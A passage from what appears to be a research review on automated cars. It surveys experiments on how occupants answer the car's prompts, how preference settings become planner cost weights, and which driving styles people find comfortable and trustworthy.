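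People approved an overtake faster with the wheel and indicator, taking 6.9 seconds on average against 14.3 seconds on the touchscreen. At the van's speed of 70 km/h, the car covers about 145 metres in the extra time. People spent 97% of the approval time looking at the oncoming road when they used the wheel and 77% when they used the touchscreen. Nineteen preferred the wheel overall and four preferred the touchscreen, but 15 preferred the touchscreen button for the approval itself, some because the indicator already has another meaning.

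Participants accepted 97.7% of the offers, and five of those overtakes went wrong. All five are listed as accidents in the results section, but the discussion describes them as cases where an oncoming vehicle had to slow down or there was a collision. Pichen and colleagues consider this rare and conclude that people behaved responsibly, but at about one bad overtake in every 95, someone who overtakes once a day would have a crash or a near miss roughly every three months. These errors happened even though participants apparently had no film or game to distract them, which is a further reason for the car to check the oncoming lane itself.

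Speaking an answer also lets people keep their eyes on the road. In the experiment by Walch and colleagues, 17 people preferred to speak and 12 to touch the screen, although speaking took about a second longer. Six of those who preferred touch distrusted speech recognition, even though the hidden experimenter had understood every answer. A real system, especially one from 2016, would have made mistakes, and fewer people would probably have preferred speaking. One participant said they would rather tap the screen than interrupt a conversation with others in the car.

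### Whether people get what they want from their answers

A driver who accepts a car's suggestion may still be making a poor decision. In *Actual Achieved Gain and Optimal Perceived Gain*, Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well people respond to suggestions, judged by what drivers themselves value. In an initial questionnaire, 315 people in China imagined a car that was always right and rated, from −10 to 10, what they would gain or lose in safety and time from each combination of suggestion and response.

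One of the three tasks was set at a junction where another vehicle might be hidden in the driver's blind spot. On average, people rated the four possible outcomes like this:

- giving way when the car advised it: 5.57;
- driving on when the car advised giving way: −3.96;
- driving on when the car advised that: 2.77;
- giving way when the car advised driving on: 0.25.

Real cars make mistakes, so the value of a response depends on the probability *p* that the suggestion is correct:

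value = *p* × (rating if the suggestion is right) + (1 − *p*) × (rating if it is wrong).

Suppose the car advises driving on and is right 90% of the time. Driving on is then worth 0.9 × 2.77 + 0.1 × (−3.96) = 2.10, while giving way is worth 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 × 5.57 = 0.78, so the occupant should follow the advice. If the car is right only 60% of the time, driving on is worth 0.08 and giving way 2.38, so the occupant should ignore it. By these ratings, the occupant should follow advice to drive on only if the car is right more than about 79% of the time.

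Zhang and colleagues ran a simulation on a desktop monitor, where participants answered by pressing keys. Besides the junction, the tasks covered overtaking slow vehicles and choosing between two routes. The researchers compared the "actual achieved gain", the total for the responses a participant made, with the "optimal perceived gain", the total the participant would have reached by always making the most valuable response.

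With no time limit, 54 people came within 15.4% of the optimum and took 3.5 seconds on average to respond. Another 54 people heard spoken suggestions from a car that was right 90% of the time, and had to answer within a fixed time after each suggestion ended. They fell short of the optimum by 24.4% with 2.5 seconds, 38.4% with 1.5 seconds and 48.8% with half a second. With less time, they followed the car's advice more often at the junction and became more cautious about overtaking and routes. One participant said, "I have no time to think but to press what I hear."

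Part of the shortfall may be disagreement rather than error. The researchers scored everyone against the average questionnaire ratings, so a participant who was more cautious than average lost points for acting on their own preferences. But such disagreement can't explain why the shortfall grew as the time limit got shorter, because the same people faced all three limits.

The cyclist example in the previous section allowed 2 seconds for deciding, which is between the time limits at which people missed 24% and 38% of the possible gain. An occupant could lose more than that, because these participants were already watching the screen and waiting for a suggestion. On the other hand, the participants had less reason to take care than they would on a road, because the simulation froze after each suggestion and never showed them what their choice led to.

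In a small follow-up, Zhang and colleagues sounded a few beeps before the suggestions that people tended to handle badly. Eight participants reached 79% of the optimum with these selective beeps, 41% when every suggestion came with beeps and 29% with none. The results are probably noisy with so few participants, since the earlier group reached 51% with only half a second to answer, far more than the 29% without beeps here. Participants did offer a plausible explanation for the pattern, saying that constant beeping would make them indifferent to it.

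### What an interruption costs

A car can give the occupant more time by speaking earlier or more often, but then it interrupts them more. The best measurements of this disruption come from announcements, which don't require an answer. Hamid, Li and Liang (2026), in *When 2Talk*, put 41 people aged 19 to 30 in the front passenger seat of a virtual Level 4 car. In different parts of the ride, they watched the road, did a counting task with regular breaks on their phone, or watched a video on it.

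Each participant rode with two versions of the car's voice. One announced each of the experiment's six events as soon as it began. The other followed a plan the researchers had fixed beforehand. It announced an approaching emergency vehicle at once, waited 20 seconds before mentioning a later arrival time or a blocked drop-off point, and said nothing about a crossing pedestrian, roadworks or a slight slowdown.

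Participants rated the selective voice as less interruptive than the one that always spoke (2.1 against 3.7 on a seven-point scale) and more appropriate (5.1 against 4.5). Trust was the same for both. But participants found the selective voice less useful (3.7 against 4.5), because it left out information that some of them wanted. When the voice stayed silent about the pedestrian, the usefulness rating fell from 4.7 to 2.4, even though participants were watching the road and could see the pedestrian. Some said they wanted to know whether the car had noticed the pedestrian. Participants who trusted automated cars least before the experiment were also the least happy with silence.

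Delaying a message had a much smaller downside. When the car held back news of the blocked drop-off for 20 seconds, the message's interruption rating fell from 4.3 to 2.5, with no significant loss of usefulness. A question about the destination could also wait, but one about overtaking a cyclist usually can't. If that question comes up at a bad moment, the car has to interrupt the occupant or use its fallback.

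Interruption ratings also varied widely among events that the car announced immediately, from 1.9 for the emergency vehicle to 4.4 for the slight slowdown. People evidently mind an interruption less when the event matters. The activity may have contributed, since the slowdown came during a video and the emergency vehicle during the counting task, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The emergency announcement was identical in both versions but scored 1.9 in one and 2.5 in the other, for no obvious reason. The larger differences are well above this 0.6-point gap, but small ones deserve little weight.

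People who answered prompts reported less disturbance than one might expect from these figures. Brand and colleagues asked how disruptive it was to get through the five scenes, and the median rating was 1 or less out of 15 for every method except manual driving, where it was 3. The car in those scenes was already stuck, so an answer got the occupant moving again. Occupants have less to gain from looking up from a game when the car is following a cyclist without difficulty. None of the experiments measured how long people took to get back into what they had been doing, which may be the larger part of the disruption when the occupant is working or reading.

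### Where the results agree and conflict

Occupants accept most of what a car suggests, with rates of 93% for avoiding an obstacle and 98% for overtaking a van. These rates could mean that the suggestions were good, or that saying yes was the easiest response. The illegal manoeuvres, the bad overtakes and the participant who pressed whatever they heard suggest that ease explains at least some of the acceptance. The acceptance rate is therefore a poor measure of how well a prompt works.

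Participants in the 2016 experiment said they would let the car proceed when the situation was clear and take over when they were unsure. Eight years later, Brand and colleagues found much the same when they asked about individual scenes. It is therefore hard to set one level of involvement for every prompt. The situations in which people most want to take over may also be the ones in which taking over at short notice is most dangerous.

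The experiments gave conflicting results on whether people like taking the wheel. Most participants in the 2016 experiment wanted to avoid it, and Brand and colleagues' participants ranked manual driving last more often than any other option. Drivers in the motorway experiment preferred it, and in *Strong Together* it did about as well as pressing a button. One possible explanation is that the two groups that disliked manual driving had trailers or games to return to, while participants in *Strong Together* were just watching the road. No experiment has directly varied what else people had to do, so this remains a guess.

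The response times, which range from 3.5 seconds to more than 14, also seem to conflict because the researchers started and stopped timing at different points. Zhang and colleagues timed only the decision, after people had heard the suggestion. Walch and colleagues included the time people spent listening to the question, and Pichen and colleagues included the time people spent looking past the van. A 3.5-second time limit for all three tasks would miss most of the answers in two of them.

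Some of the evidence is old, and most of it comes from small groups. The oldest experiment dates from 2016, and two others from 2020. Apart from the questionnaire with 315 people, no group had more than 54 participants, and the group that tested selective beeps had eight. Many participants were in their twenties. All the experiments were also limited by their use of simulators and short sessions.

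Most of the prompts were also about facts, such as whether a pedestrian meant to cross or whether the oncoming lane was clear. Cars will need less help with such questions as their perception improves, but that improvement will not reveal whether the occupant is in a hurry. In these experiments, the prompt closest to that kind of question offered a choice between two routes.

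## How preset preferences shape the driving

A preset gives the car some version of the occupant's wishes before it reaches a cyclist. The planning software can use those wishes only as numbers, such as the weight given to each second of delay, or as rules that forbid a manoeuvre.

### From a setting to a manoeuvre

The planner in *RACP* (2024) follows a widely used procedure. It generates many candidate trajectories, covering manoeuvres such as keeping speed, yielding and changing lanes. It removes those that the car can't physically follow or that would cause a collision, gives each of the rest a penalty score, and picks the one with the lowest. *An Autonomous Driving Framework for Long-term Decision-making and Short-term Trajectory Planning* (2020) likewise separates hard constraints, which eliminate a candidate, from soft constraints, which only add to its penalty score.

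The cost is usually a weighted sum. For the cyclist scene, it could be:

cost = *a* × delay + *b* × discomfort + *c* × closeness to the cyclist.

Suppose, using illustrative numbers, that staying behind the cyclist adds 20 seconds of delay, and that overtaking adds no delay but 1 unit of closeness. Both options are equally comfortable, so discomfort doesn't affect the choice, and the closeness weight *c* is 1. If the delay weight *a* is 0.03 per second, the penalty is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 for waiting and 1 for overtaking, so the car waits. If *a* is 0.08, the penalty for waiting rises to 1.6 and the car overtakes.

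The two options are equally good when *a* is 0.05. An occupant who raises the weight from 0.01 to 0.04 will see no change behind this cyclist, but a smaller increase, from 0.04 to 0.06, reverses the decision. The turning point also depends on the scene. If the road widens after only 10 seconds, the turning point rises to 0.1, and even the car with a weight of 0.08 waits.

Only the proportions between the weights matter, since doubling all of them doubles every cost and leaves the order of the options unchanged. In *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026) put their planner's weights on a scale from 1 to 10 and divide each by the average, so raising every weight from 5 to 10 would not change the driving.

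The car can overtake only if it can keep the required clearance. If it must leave 1.5 metres and the road allows only 1.2, the planner rules out overtaking before it compares the options. The car then waits, even with a delay weight of 100.

### How far a setting can reach

According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), engineers typically fix both the weights and the safety limits, but changing the limits could extend personalisation from comfort to risk tolerance. In *Drive My Way* (2026), a style command sets the weights, the preferred speed and the minimum time to collision, which is how long two road users would take to hit each other if neither changed speed or direction. An occupant could use such a setting to widen the margins, but a designer would need to set a lower limit to stop anyone from choosing dangerously narrow ones.

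*Preference-Adaptive Control in Autonomous Driving* (Mo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives collision risk a fixed half of the weighting and lets the passenger's preferences divide only the other half between speed, smooth acceleration and avoiding motion sickness. A separate safety supervisor checks each planned movement and replaces it if it looks dangerous. The car had no collisions in almost 3,500 simulated motorway drives of up to a minute each, and the supervisor intervened in 1.6% of control steps while the system was learning.

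However, the supervisor and the planner's emergency fallback didn't stay within the comfort limits. They exceeded the car's motion limits 106 times. Sideways acceleration once reached 11.7 m/s², against a limit of 2.2, which a passenger who had chosen a gentle ride would have felt as a violent swerve.

The weights also need a permitted range. Bi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used simulation to find this range in *A Large-Language-Model Supported Personalized Driving Framework for Lane Change in Highway Scenarios*. They started from the default values of Apollo, an open-source driving system, and excluded values that caused planning to fail or made the car abandon lane changes or cross the road boundary. The road's speed limit applies in every mode.

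### Modes, sliders, rules and sample drives

Occupants can express a preference in several forms, which differ in how much they have to understand:

| Form of setting | In the cyclist scene | What the occupant must understand | How finely it controls the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named mode | "Sporty" raises the delay weight, along with much else | What the label means on the road | Coarsely, because one choice moves many parameters together |
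| Sliders | The occupant sets how far back the car starts to overtake | What each parameter does and how they interact | Finely, but only for the parameters on offer |
| Rule | "Never overtake cyclists" removes the overtake | Every situation the rule will cover | Completely where it applies and not at all elsewhere |
| Choices between sample drives | The occupant picks a clip of the car waiting or overtaking | Only which drive they prefer | Finely in principle, but only after many answers |

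A named mode can set many driving parameters at once, twelve in the design by Bi and colleagues. Their conservative mode penalises abrupt changes in forward acceleration 15 times as heavily as the aggressive mode. Lane changes took 2.5 seconds on average with the quickest setting and 6.2 seconds with the gentlest.

The labels came from sorting 425 simulated lane changes into three groups by how the car moved, and no passengers judged whether the "aggressive" mode felt aggressive. Each mode also had three steps of intensity, but turning up the aggressive mode would have made the car drive more calmly. On a simulated Austrian motorway, the step meant to be the most aggressive took 3.7 seconds to change lanes, while the mildest took 2.5.

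Sliders avoid vague labels but require the occupant to know more. Shah, Weber and Luedtke (2026), in *Empirical Validation of Human-Centered Driving Style Parameterization in Highly Automated Vehicles*, let 14 people in a simulator adjust three settings on a screen: the time gap at which the car starts to overtake, the sideways acceleration, and the distance for moving back into the lane. All three are measurable, but their effects aren't obvious. An occupant might choose a long gap to be cautious without realising that it also makes the car pull out sooner.

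In an earlier experiment by the same group, participants often chose ready-made styles called defensive, relaxed and sporty, and most settled on a stable set of parameters. Shah and colleagues recommend offering such styles together with finer adjustments. *STAGE* (2026) replaces separate modes with a continuous style value that so far mainly represents aggressiveness. A single value is easy to set, but occupants can't use it to request both brisk driving on motorways and patient driving behind cyclists.

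A rule such as "Never overtake cyclists" can express that wish. Like the clearance limit, it removes the overtake before the planner compares costs. A rule is the easiest setting to predict in ordinary cases, but it applies just as strictly when the delay is 20 minutes as when it is 20 seconds. It may also leave the car stuck behind a cyclist who has stopped at the roadside to look at a map. The occupant could add exceptions, such as allowing the car to overtake if waiting would take more than a minute, but would have to think of each one beforehand.

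### Estimating weights from choices

Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, proposed letting people compare drives because people find it difficult to put a number on how much a manoeuvre is worth. The system shows two drives through the same scene and the person picks one. The system then updates its estimate of how much each feature of a drive matters to that person, moving towards weights that would explain the choice. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) estimates weights for seven features in this way, including the car's speed, its position in the lane and its distance from other cars.

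The calculation has to allow for people sometimes picking the drive they like less. A common formula, the Bradley–Terry model, makes a choice more likely the cheaper it is by the person's own weights:

probability of choosing overtaking = 1 / (1 + e^(cost of overtaking − cost of waiting)).

In the cyclist scene, someone with a delay weight of 0.08 would choose the overtaking clip about 65% of the time, and someone with a weight of 0.03 about 40% of the time. Suppose the system initially assigns the two weights equal probability. If the occupant picks the overtaking clip, the probability of the higher weight rises only from 50% to 62%. It takes five such choices in a row to reach 92%, even with just one weight and two possible values.

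A system can learn faster if it chooses its questions well. Sadigh and colleagues pick each question to rule out as many possible weights as they can. But *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) points out that this method can produce pairs of drives that are almost equally good. People struggle to tell such drives apart, so their answers reveal little about what they want.

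Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023), in *A Safe Preference Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles*, tested how well a system could learn people's preferences from comparisons, with eight people for each of two simulated scenes. Each person made 50 choices between pairs of drives that all obeyed the traffic rules. The system learned from 35 of the choices and predicted the other 15. It was right 77% of the time when the car was approaching a stop sign and 91% of the time when it was approaching a pedestrian on a crossing, compared with about 50% for guessing. Predictions were worse for people who answered differently when shown the same pairs again. The researchers say that even 50 pairs could be overwhelming, and these covered only one kind of scene.

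Their method also prevents the system from learning to break the law. It scores each drive by how well it satisfies the traffic rule, and the score is positive if the car obeys the rule and negative if it doesn't. Because the weights are always positive, they can't rank a drive that breaks the rule above one that obeys it. Karagulle and colleagues compared this with two ordinary learning methods, using one participant's answers about the stop sign. After training only on lawful drives, the ordinary methods ranked the lawful drive higher in just 40% and 31% of pairs with one lawful and one unlawful drive. Adding unlawful examples to the training raised these figures to 87% and 100%, but gave no guarantee for new cases.

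The estimated weights may also differ less between people than expected. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), users had similar weights for speed and for distance from other cars, and differed widely only in where they wanted the car in its lane. The researchers had restricted some weights to keep the driving legal, which may have hidden other differences. But if people largely agree about speed and distance, answering dozens of questions would gain them little over a good default.

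### Where presets fail

Weights that suit one situation can be dangerous in another. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues had a language model turn descriptions of situations into weights. One description was of a car that had safely joined a motorway lane, had a clear path and should accelerate. When the researchers used the resulting weights from the start of the manoeuvre, before the car had merged, it collided with another vehicle. The planner gave trajectories with a high estimated probability of collision a very large penalty that users couldn't change, but this didn't prevent the crash. The researchers avoided it by switching to the accelerating weights only after the merge. An occupant who chose "brisk" while thinking of an open motorway could have a similar problem, unless the car removes dangerous options whatever the setting.

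Some preferences don't fit a weighted sum. Mo and colleagues simulated a passenger who wanted to go fast but couldn't tolerate motion sickness above 1 on a scale from 0 to 10. The weights the system learned from 256 drives made the car slightly faster. But in one of four test drives with a passenger who got sick easily, the sickness score stayed at or above 1 for almost eight seconds. No test drive had reached that level with the original equal weights. In a weighted sum, enough extra speed can always make up for a little more sickness, but this passenger needed a fixed limit. Many people who get carsick would probably recognise that preference.

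Settings can also conflict. In another test by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, the user asked the car to be "super fast" and then to keep it safe because of heavy traffic. When the second request came after the first had taken effect, the language model kept a target speed of 15 metres per second and gave more weight to collision risk. When the second request came as a correction before the first had taken effect, the target speed was 12 metres per second. Rules conflict more sharply. If an occupant forbids overtaking cyclists and also wants to arrive by nine, they have to say which matters more. Otherwise the car will follow the priority its designer chose.

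Many people can't express their preferences as numbers. In *User-Driven Adaptation*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked 20 people how much they cared about journey time, scenery and road surface when choosing a route. The participants then watched videos of simulated rides and answered again, and only seven gave the same weights both times. One had opposed longer routes but changed their mind after seeing how noisy and bumpy the shorter ones were. People may need to experience the consequences of a setting before they can choose it sensibly.

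Occupants can describe their wishes in ordinary language instead of setting numbers, but the system can misinterpret them. Bi and colleagues tested seven fairly small language models on 80 direct and 80 indirect commands. Given similar examples, the models picked the right driving style for 97% of the direct commands but only 82% of the indirect ones, such as mentions of being in a hurry. Other language models wrote the commands, so the results may not carry over to real occupants. Martinez-Baselga and colleagues reduce the risk of misinterpretation by having the car describe the planned change in plain words and wait for the user's approval.

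A car may not drive the way an occupant wants even when the system understands the request correctly. In a simulation by Martinez-Baselga and colleagues, a user reported feeling dizzy, and the language model sensibly raised the penalties for accelerating and for turning the wheel quickly. But the car did slightly more of both than it did after the user asked for normal driving. The researchers conclude that requests for comfort made the ride smoother, which these two measurements contradict. The differences are small and come from a single merging scene, where the surrounding traffic largely determined what the car could do. Still, an occupant who has approved a description of the ride can't judge the ride itself until it is under way.

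### What happens if nobody changes the default

An occupant who never opens the settings menu gets the designer's defaults. In the cyclist scene, raising the default delay weight from 0.04 to 0.06 would make every unadjusted car overtake instead of wait. The default could therefore affect more journeys than all the other settings combined.

The route experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that a reasonable-looking default can suit few people. The system started with equal weights for time, scenery and road surface. These were close to what most participants later said they wanted, with a median similarity of 0.93, where 1 means identical proportions. Yet only four of the 20 participants ranked the resulting route first out of four, and twelve ranked it third or fourth. As with the cyclist, a small difference in weights can change the decision.

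The system then adjusted the weights after each complaint, and by the third map 19 participants ranked its route first. Each map had different routes and there was no comparison group, so differences between the maps may explain some of the improvement. Journey time mattered less than it would in real life because the rides lasted only 40 to 80 seconds.

It is not yet known how many occupants would keep the default settings. Zhang and colleagues invited complaints after every ride, and Shah and colleagues encouraged participants to explore the settings. People in both experiments were therefore prompted to adjust the car, and they may behave very differently when commuting in their own.

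## What people choose in advance, and how the ride feels

An occupant who changes the default needs to know what kind of ride they will like. According to *Identifying Preferred Driving Styles of Automated Vehicles Through Drivers' Feedback* (2025), little is known about how drivers identify the style they prefer and communicate it to the car. Many people who set up an automated car will have driven for years, so they might want it to drive as they do. If so, the car could record and copy their driving, and nobody would need a settings menu.

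### Whether people want a car that drives as they do

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2017) tested this guess on 15 students. Participants first drove a 9.6-mile route in a simple simulator with a projection screen, a steering wheel and pedals. On a later day, they rode as passengers through parts of the route while the car drove in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another participant's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out small steering wobbles so that participants wouldn't recognise their own driving.

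To compare the styles, the researchers gave each drive a defensiveness score based on measurements such as the distance to the car in front, the speed through a junction and how early the car braked. On average, participants preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own. Nine of the 15 preferred a style other than their own in at least one of the four driving tasks.

The difference was clear in only two tasks: changing lanes around a slow car while another approached fast in the next lane, and stopping at a red light before a left turn. In a simpler lane change, several participants had driven more cautiously than the car's defensive style, and on average participants preferred a less cautious style than their own. One of them complained that in a replay of their own driving "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably". The statistical evidence for the overall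 shift is also weaker than it looks, because the main test treated each person's four tasks as if they came from different people.

Participants nevertheless thought they were choosing their own style. Depending on the task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they had rated as closest to their own, but 46% to 67% failed to identify their actual style. The defensiveness of the style they believed was theirs correlated strongly with that of the style they preferred (0.86, where 1 is a perfect correlation), but less with that of their actual style (0.40).

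Basu and colleagues conclude that people want a car to drive the way they think they drive. Alternatively, people may decide which ride they like and then assume that they drive that way. Participants gave both ratings in the same interview, so the experiment can't show which judgement came first. In either case, an occupant who chose a setting called "drive like me" might be disappointed if the car copied their actual driving.

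### Later tests of copying the driver

Haselberger, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences*, reached a similar result with better equipment, a full car cabin on a moving platform surrounded by a curved screen. Ten of the 42 participants had to stop because of motion sickness, leaving 32. On a winding country road, the car drove passively, kept exactly to the centre of the lane, drove sportily or replayed the participant's own steering. Participants rated the passive style most comfortable (8.4 out of 10), followed by the lane-centred style (7.9), their own steering (7.1) and the sporty style (5.8).

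Only 18% of participants clearly recognised the replay as their own driving, and 23% saw no similarity at all. Their recorded steering may have been worse than usual, since half had never used a driving simulator. The car also controlled the speed while they steered, so the replay couldn't reproduce how fast they would normally take a bend.

Shah and colleagues let people adjust the car instead of rating finished styles. The 14 participants first drove a simulated motorway themselves, then rode in an automated car and changed its settings until the ride seemed comfortable. The car ended up driving more slowly and smoothly than they had, with larger gaps and closer to the centre of the lane. Some of these differences probably came from the software. Participants couldn't set the lane position, for example, and an automated car tends to hold the centre more exactly than a person does. The experiment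 had no questionnaire on comfort or trust, so it didn't measure how much better people liked the settings they had chosen.

Results from a real motorway fit the earlier findings less well. In *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023) asked 42 Mercedes-Benz employees to drive normally along a motorway near Stuttgart and then, on the return drive, to drive as they would want a Level 3 car to. The researchers scored both drives from 0 (very defensive) to 1 (very aggressive), using top speed, following gaps and time spent above the speed limit. The averages were 0.38 for normal driving and 0.36 for the return drive, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

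This seems to contradict the preference for a more defensive car, but people may not be able to show from the driver's seat what they would like as a passenger. The participants in the motorway study had some sense of this problem. They rated their own driving as sportier when they imagined how a passenger would describe it.

They then rode along the same route in the passenger seat of a car with a defensive style, which scored 0.18 on average. A safety driver monitored its Level 2 assistance systems and occasionally intervened, while participants rated the ride as if they were in a Level 3 car. On a scale from −3 to 3, people whose own driving was similar to the car's rated its comfort at 2.26 on average, and those who normally drove more aggressively rated it at 1.83. Safety ratings showed no such relationship.

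Every participant rode in the same defensive style, so the people whose driving matched it were also the cautious drivers. The comfort gap could mean that people prefer a car that drives as they do, or that cautious drivers are more comfortable with any style. To find out which, an experiment would have to give some cautious drivers a brisk car.

After the ride, 26 of the 42 participants listed the defensive style as one they would want in a Level 3 car. The other 16 were particularly dissatisfied with the car's choice of lane, which they rated −1.21 for comfort, compared with 0.21 among those who liked the style. People who complained about lane choice wanted, for instance, to move left to go faster or to make room for a merging car. A setting for gentler acceleration wouldn't help them, because they wanted the car to change lanes at different times.

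Age may explain some of the conflicting results. Vasile and colleagues describe one earlier study in which both younger and older people preferred the driving style of a younger driver. In another, younger drivers preferred a defensive style and rejected their own style most strongly. In a third, older drivers preferred their own style to a more aggressive one.

*Should my automated car drive as I do?* says earlier studies converge on a benefit from copying the driver, while Haselberger and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. The experiments above support Haselberger and colleagues' view. They give little reason to copy a person's driving exactly, and somewhat more reason to start with a calm style and let brisk drivers adjust it.

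### What makes a ride comfortable

*Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, by Peng, Merat and colleagues, examined whether a car feels comfortable if it drives like a human, as engineers sometimes hope. The study used the University of Leeds driving simulator, which moves to reproduce some of the forces of a real ride. The 24 participants, aged 20 to 49, experienced three driving styles on a simulated English country road. Two were recordings of human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a machine-learning program trained on the driving of ten people.

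Participants rated 24 sections of the road for comfort and naturalness, meaning how close the driving was to their own. They gave the two sets of ratings on different days, about a week apart on average. The odds of a higher comfort rating were about seven times as high for the defensive human driver as for the program, and four times as high as for the aggressive human driver. Participants rated both human styles as more natural than the program, and the defensive style as the most natural.

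The program looked only one second ahead and kept changing speed, which could make the ride feel jerky, so its low scores don't show that machine driving is uncomfortable in general. In the experiment by Haselberger and colleagues, participants found the mechanical-looking style that held the centre of the lane more comfortable than a replay of their own steering. Smoothness seems to matter more for comfort than resemblance to human driving.

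The Leeds experiment also shows that people can recognise a style as similar to their own without wanting to be driven that way. Eleven participants scored high on sensation seeking, the tendency to look for thrills and take risks, in a questionnaire. They rated the aggressive style about as close to their own driving as the defensive one, but found the defensive one much more comfortable. Basu's participants, by contrast, mostly preferred the style they thought was theirs. One reason may be that the Leeds participants judged comfort and naturalness on separate days, so one answer was less likely to influence the other.

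*User comfort and naturalness of automated driving*, a later analysis of the same rides by Peng, Wei and colleagues, looked at which movements of the car predicted the ratings. It used the largest value of each movement on each stretch of road, such as the hardest braking or the sharpest sideways pull. Sideways acceleration had the strongest relationship with comfort, with ratings falling by 0.93 points on a scale from −5 to 5 for each standard deviation increase. Ratings also fell by 0.57 points for each standard deviation increase in how abruptly the car's turning speed changed.

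Forward acceleration and braking had no clear effect on comfort, probably because the route had many bends and no events that required sudden braking. The result would probably be different in town traffic. Stretches with higher forward jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes) were slightly more comfortable, although engineers usually try to keep jerk low. The researchers suggest that a strong jerk may be too brief to bother people, but they have not tested this.

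For the cyclist scene, these findings suggest that how sharply the car swings out may matter more to an occupant than how briskly it accelerates past. But no single movement reliably predicts how a particular person will feel. The car's movements explained only 11% of the variation in comfort ratings, which rose to 47% when the analysis also accounted for who was riding and which of the three styles the car used. A designer could therefore reduce discomfort for most people by limiting sideways acceleration, but would still need to allow for individual differences.

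### Rain, trucks and bends

A fixed setting suits an occupant only if they want roughly the same driving in different conditions. Haselberger and colleagues tested this by repeating every style in clear weather and in rain, with four oncoming trucks on each drive. At set points along the road, participants rated how relaxed they felt. Higher numbers in this table mean more relaxed:

| Driving style | Clear weather | Rain | Nothing oncoming | Oncoming truck |
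|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | 1.46 | 1.19 | 1.34 | 1.31 |
| Lane-centred | 1.04 | 1.17 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Own steering replayed | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.66 |
| Sporty | 0.50 | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.10 |

The order of the styles was the same in every condition. This favours presets, because a group that prefers the passive style on a dry road also prefers it in the rain. But the size of the differences between styles changed a lot. In the rain, people lost most of the relaxation they had felt in the sporty car, and the passive style's lead over the lane-centred one almost disappeared. Bends also made the sporty car significantly less relaxing but had little effect on the other styles.

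These averages could hide individuals who switched from one style to another. An occupant who enjoys a sporty setting on a dry evening may regret it in a downpour. The car could avoid this by driving more gently in rain on every setting, as human drivers often do. In the replays, people's own steering from the rainy drive was slightly more relaxing to sit through than their steering from the dry one, which is consistent with this idea, although the difference could be chance.

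Trucks made every style less relaxing except the passive one, which moved about 20 centimetres away from them. Yet only 15% of participants clearly noticed that the styles reacted differently to oncoming traffic, and 20% noticed no difference. People may therefore benefit from behaviour they would not think to ask for. Such details are probably better left to the designer than offered as another setting.

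Preferences also varied with the situation in other studies. Basu and colleagues found that the gap between people's own driving style and the style they preferred depended significantly on the driving task. In *I don't like things where I do not have control*, participants' trust in the car was fairly stable across scenes, but how much autonomy they wanted it to have depended heavily on the scene. Asked about trust, one participant said that "in a situation like that" they would take over and drive. People can't express that wish through a driving-style preset, because the preset controls only how the car drives, not who is in charge.

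### How settings change during a ride

People who can adjust the car during the ride often settle on a set of values. Trende, Krefting and colleagues (2023), in *Investigation of Graphical User Interfaces for Online Driving Style Customization*, observed this in 11 people, who each took two 15-minute rides along a simulated country road. Before setting off, all 11 chose "Relaxed" over "Defensive" and "Sport", which matched how they had described their own driving in a questionnaire. They could then adjust the details on a touchscreen and experience the effect immediately.

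Participants changed each setting between four and six times on average, and made the last change about six to nine minutes into the ride. The researchers counted someone as settled if their final adjustments came, on average, at least two minutes before the end. By this fairly generous standard, eight participants settled and three did not. The table compares the three ready-made styles with the average settings at the end of the second ride, when participants had the most options:

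| Setting | Defensive | Relaxed | Sport | Participants' final average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time gap when following | 2.0 s | 1.6 s | 1.0 s | 1.6 s |
| Time gap at which overtaking starts | 3.5 s | 2.8 s | 2.0 s | 3.4 s |
| Sideways acceleration (software's own scale) | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| Distance before moving back into the lane | 30 m | 20 m | 10 m | 15 m |

Participants chose "Relaxed" beforehand but ended up with a mixture of the three styles. They followed the car in front at the relaxed distance, pulled out almost as early as in the defensive style, and moved sideways as quickly as in the sporty one. Trende and colleagues interpret the changes as a sign that the original settings were not safe enough for people's tastes. Pulling out early fits that explanation, but the quicker sideways movement and the shorter distance for moving back do not.

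The experiment supports the recommendation by Shah and colleagues to combine named styles with finer adjustments. It is weaker evidence that people settle on values because the interface is clear, since it had no confusing screen for comparison. Eight of the 11 participants settled with the simpler screen, which had three settings, and eight with the more detailed one, which had five. They did so during short rides on one kind of road, so the experiment doesn't show that they would be happy with the same values in a city.

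As in the earlier route experiment, people seem to have learned part of what they wanted only by riding. Preferences set just once, at the dealership, would not reflect what people learn this way, so occupants need an easy way to correct a bad first choice.

### How driving style affects trust

In the experiment by Haselberger and colleagues, participants trusted the passive car more than the sporty one (3.95 against 3.04 out of 5). They also thought the sporty car was more likely to have a system failure, although both ran the same control software with different settings. Driving style can therefore make trust poorly calibrated, because an occupant who switches to a gentle style may feel that the car has become more reliable even though it is no better at detecting a pedestrian.

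Too much caution may also make people uneasy. *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles under Distinct Driving Styles* compared aggressive and hesitant driving in a simulator, using trust ratings, brain activity and eye movements. The responses differed in ways that suggest the two styles cause distrust differently. The study had only 13 participants, so this result is preliminary, but it is a reason not to assume that people will always trust the most defensive setting most.

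Participants' trust in automated systems rose slightly after the motorway ride, from 3.47 to 3.64 out of 5. The increase did not depend significantly on whether the car's driving style matched the participant's own. But Vasile and colleagues asked about automated systems in general, so their questionnaire may have missed differences in trust towards this particular car. All the participants worked for the car's manufacturer, though not on driver assistance, and already had a positive attitude to automation.

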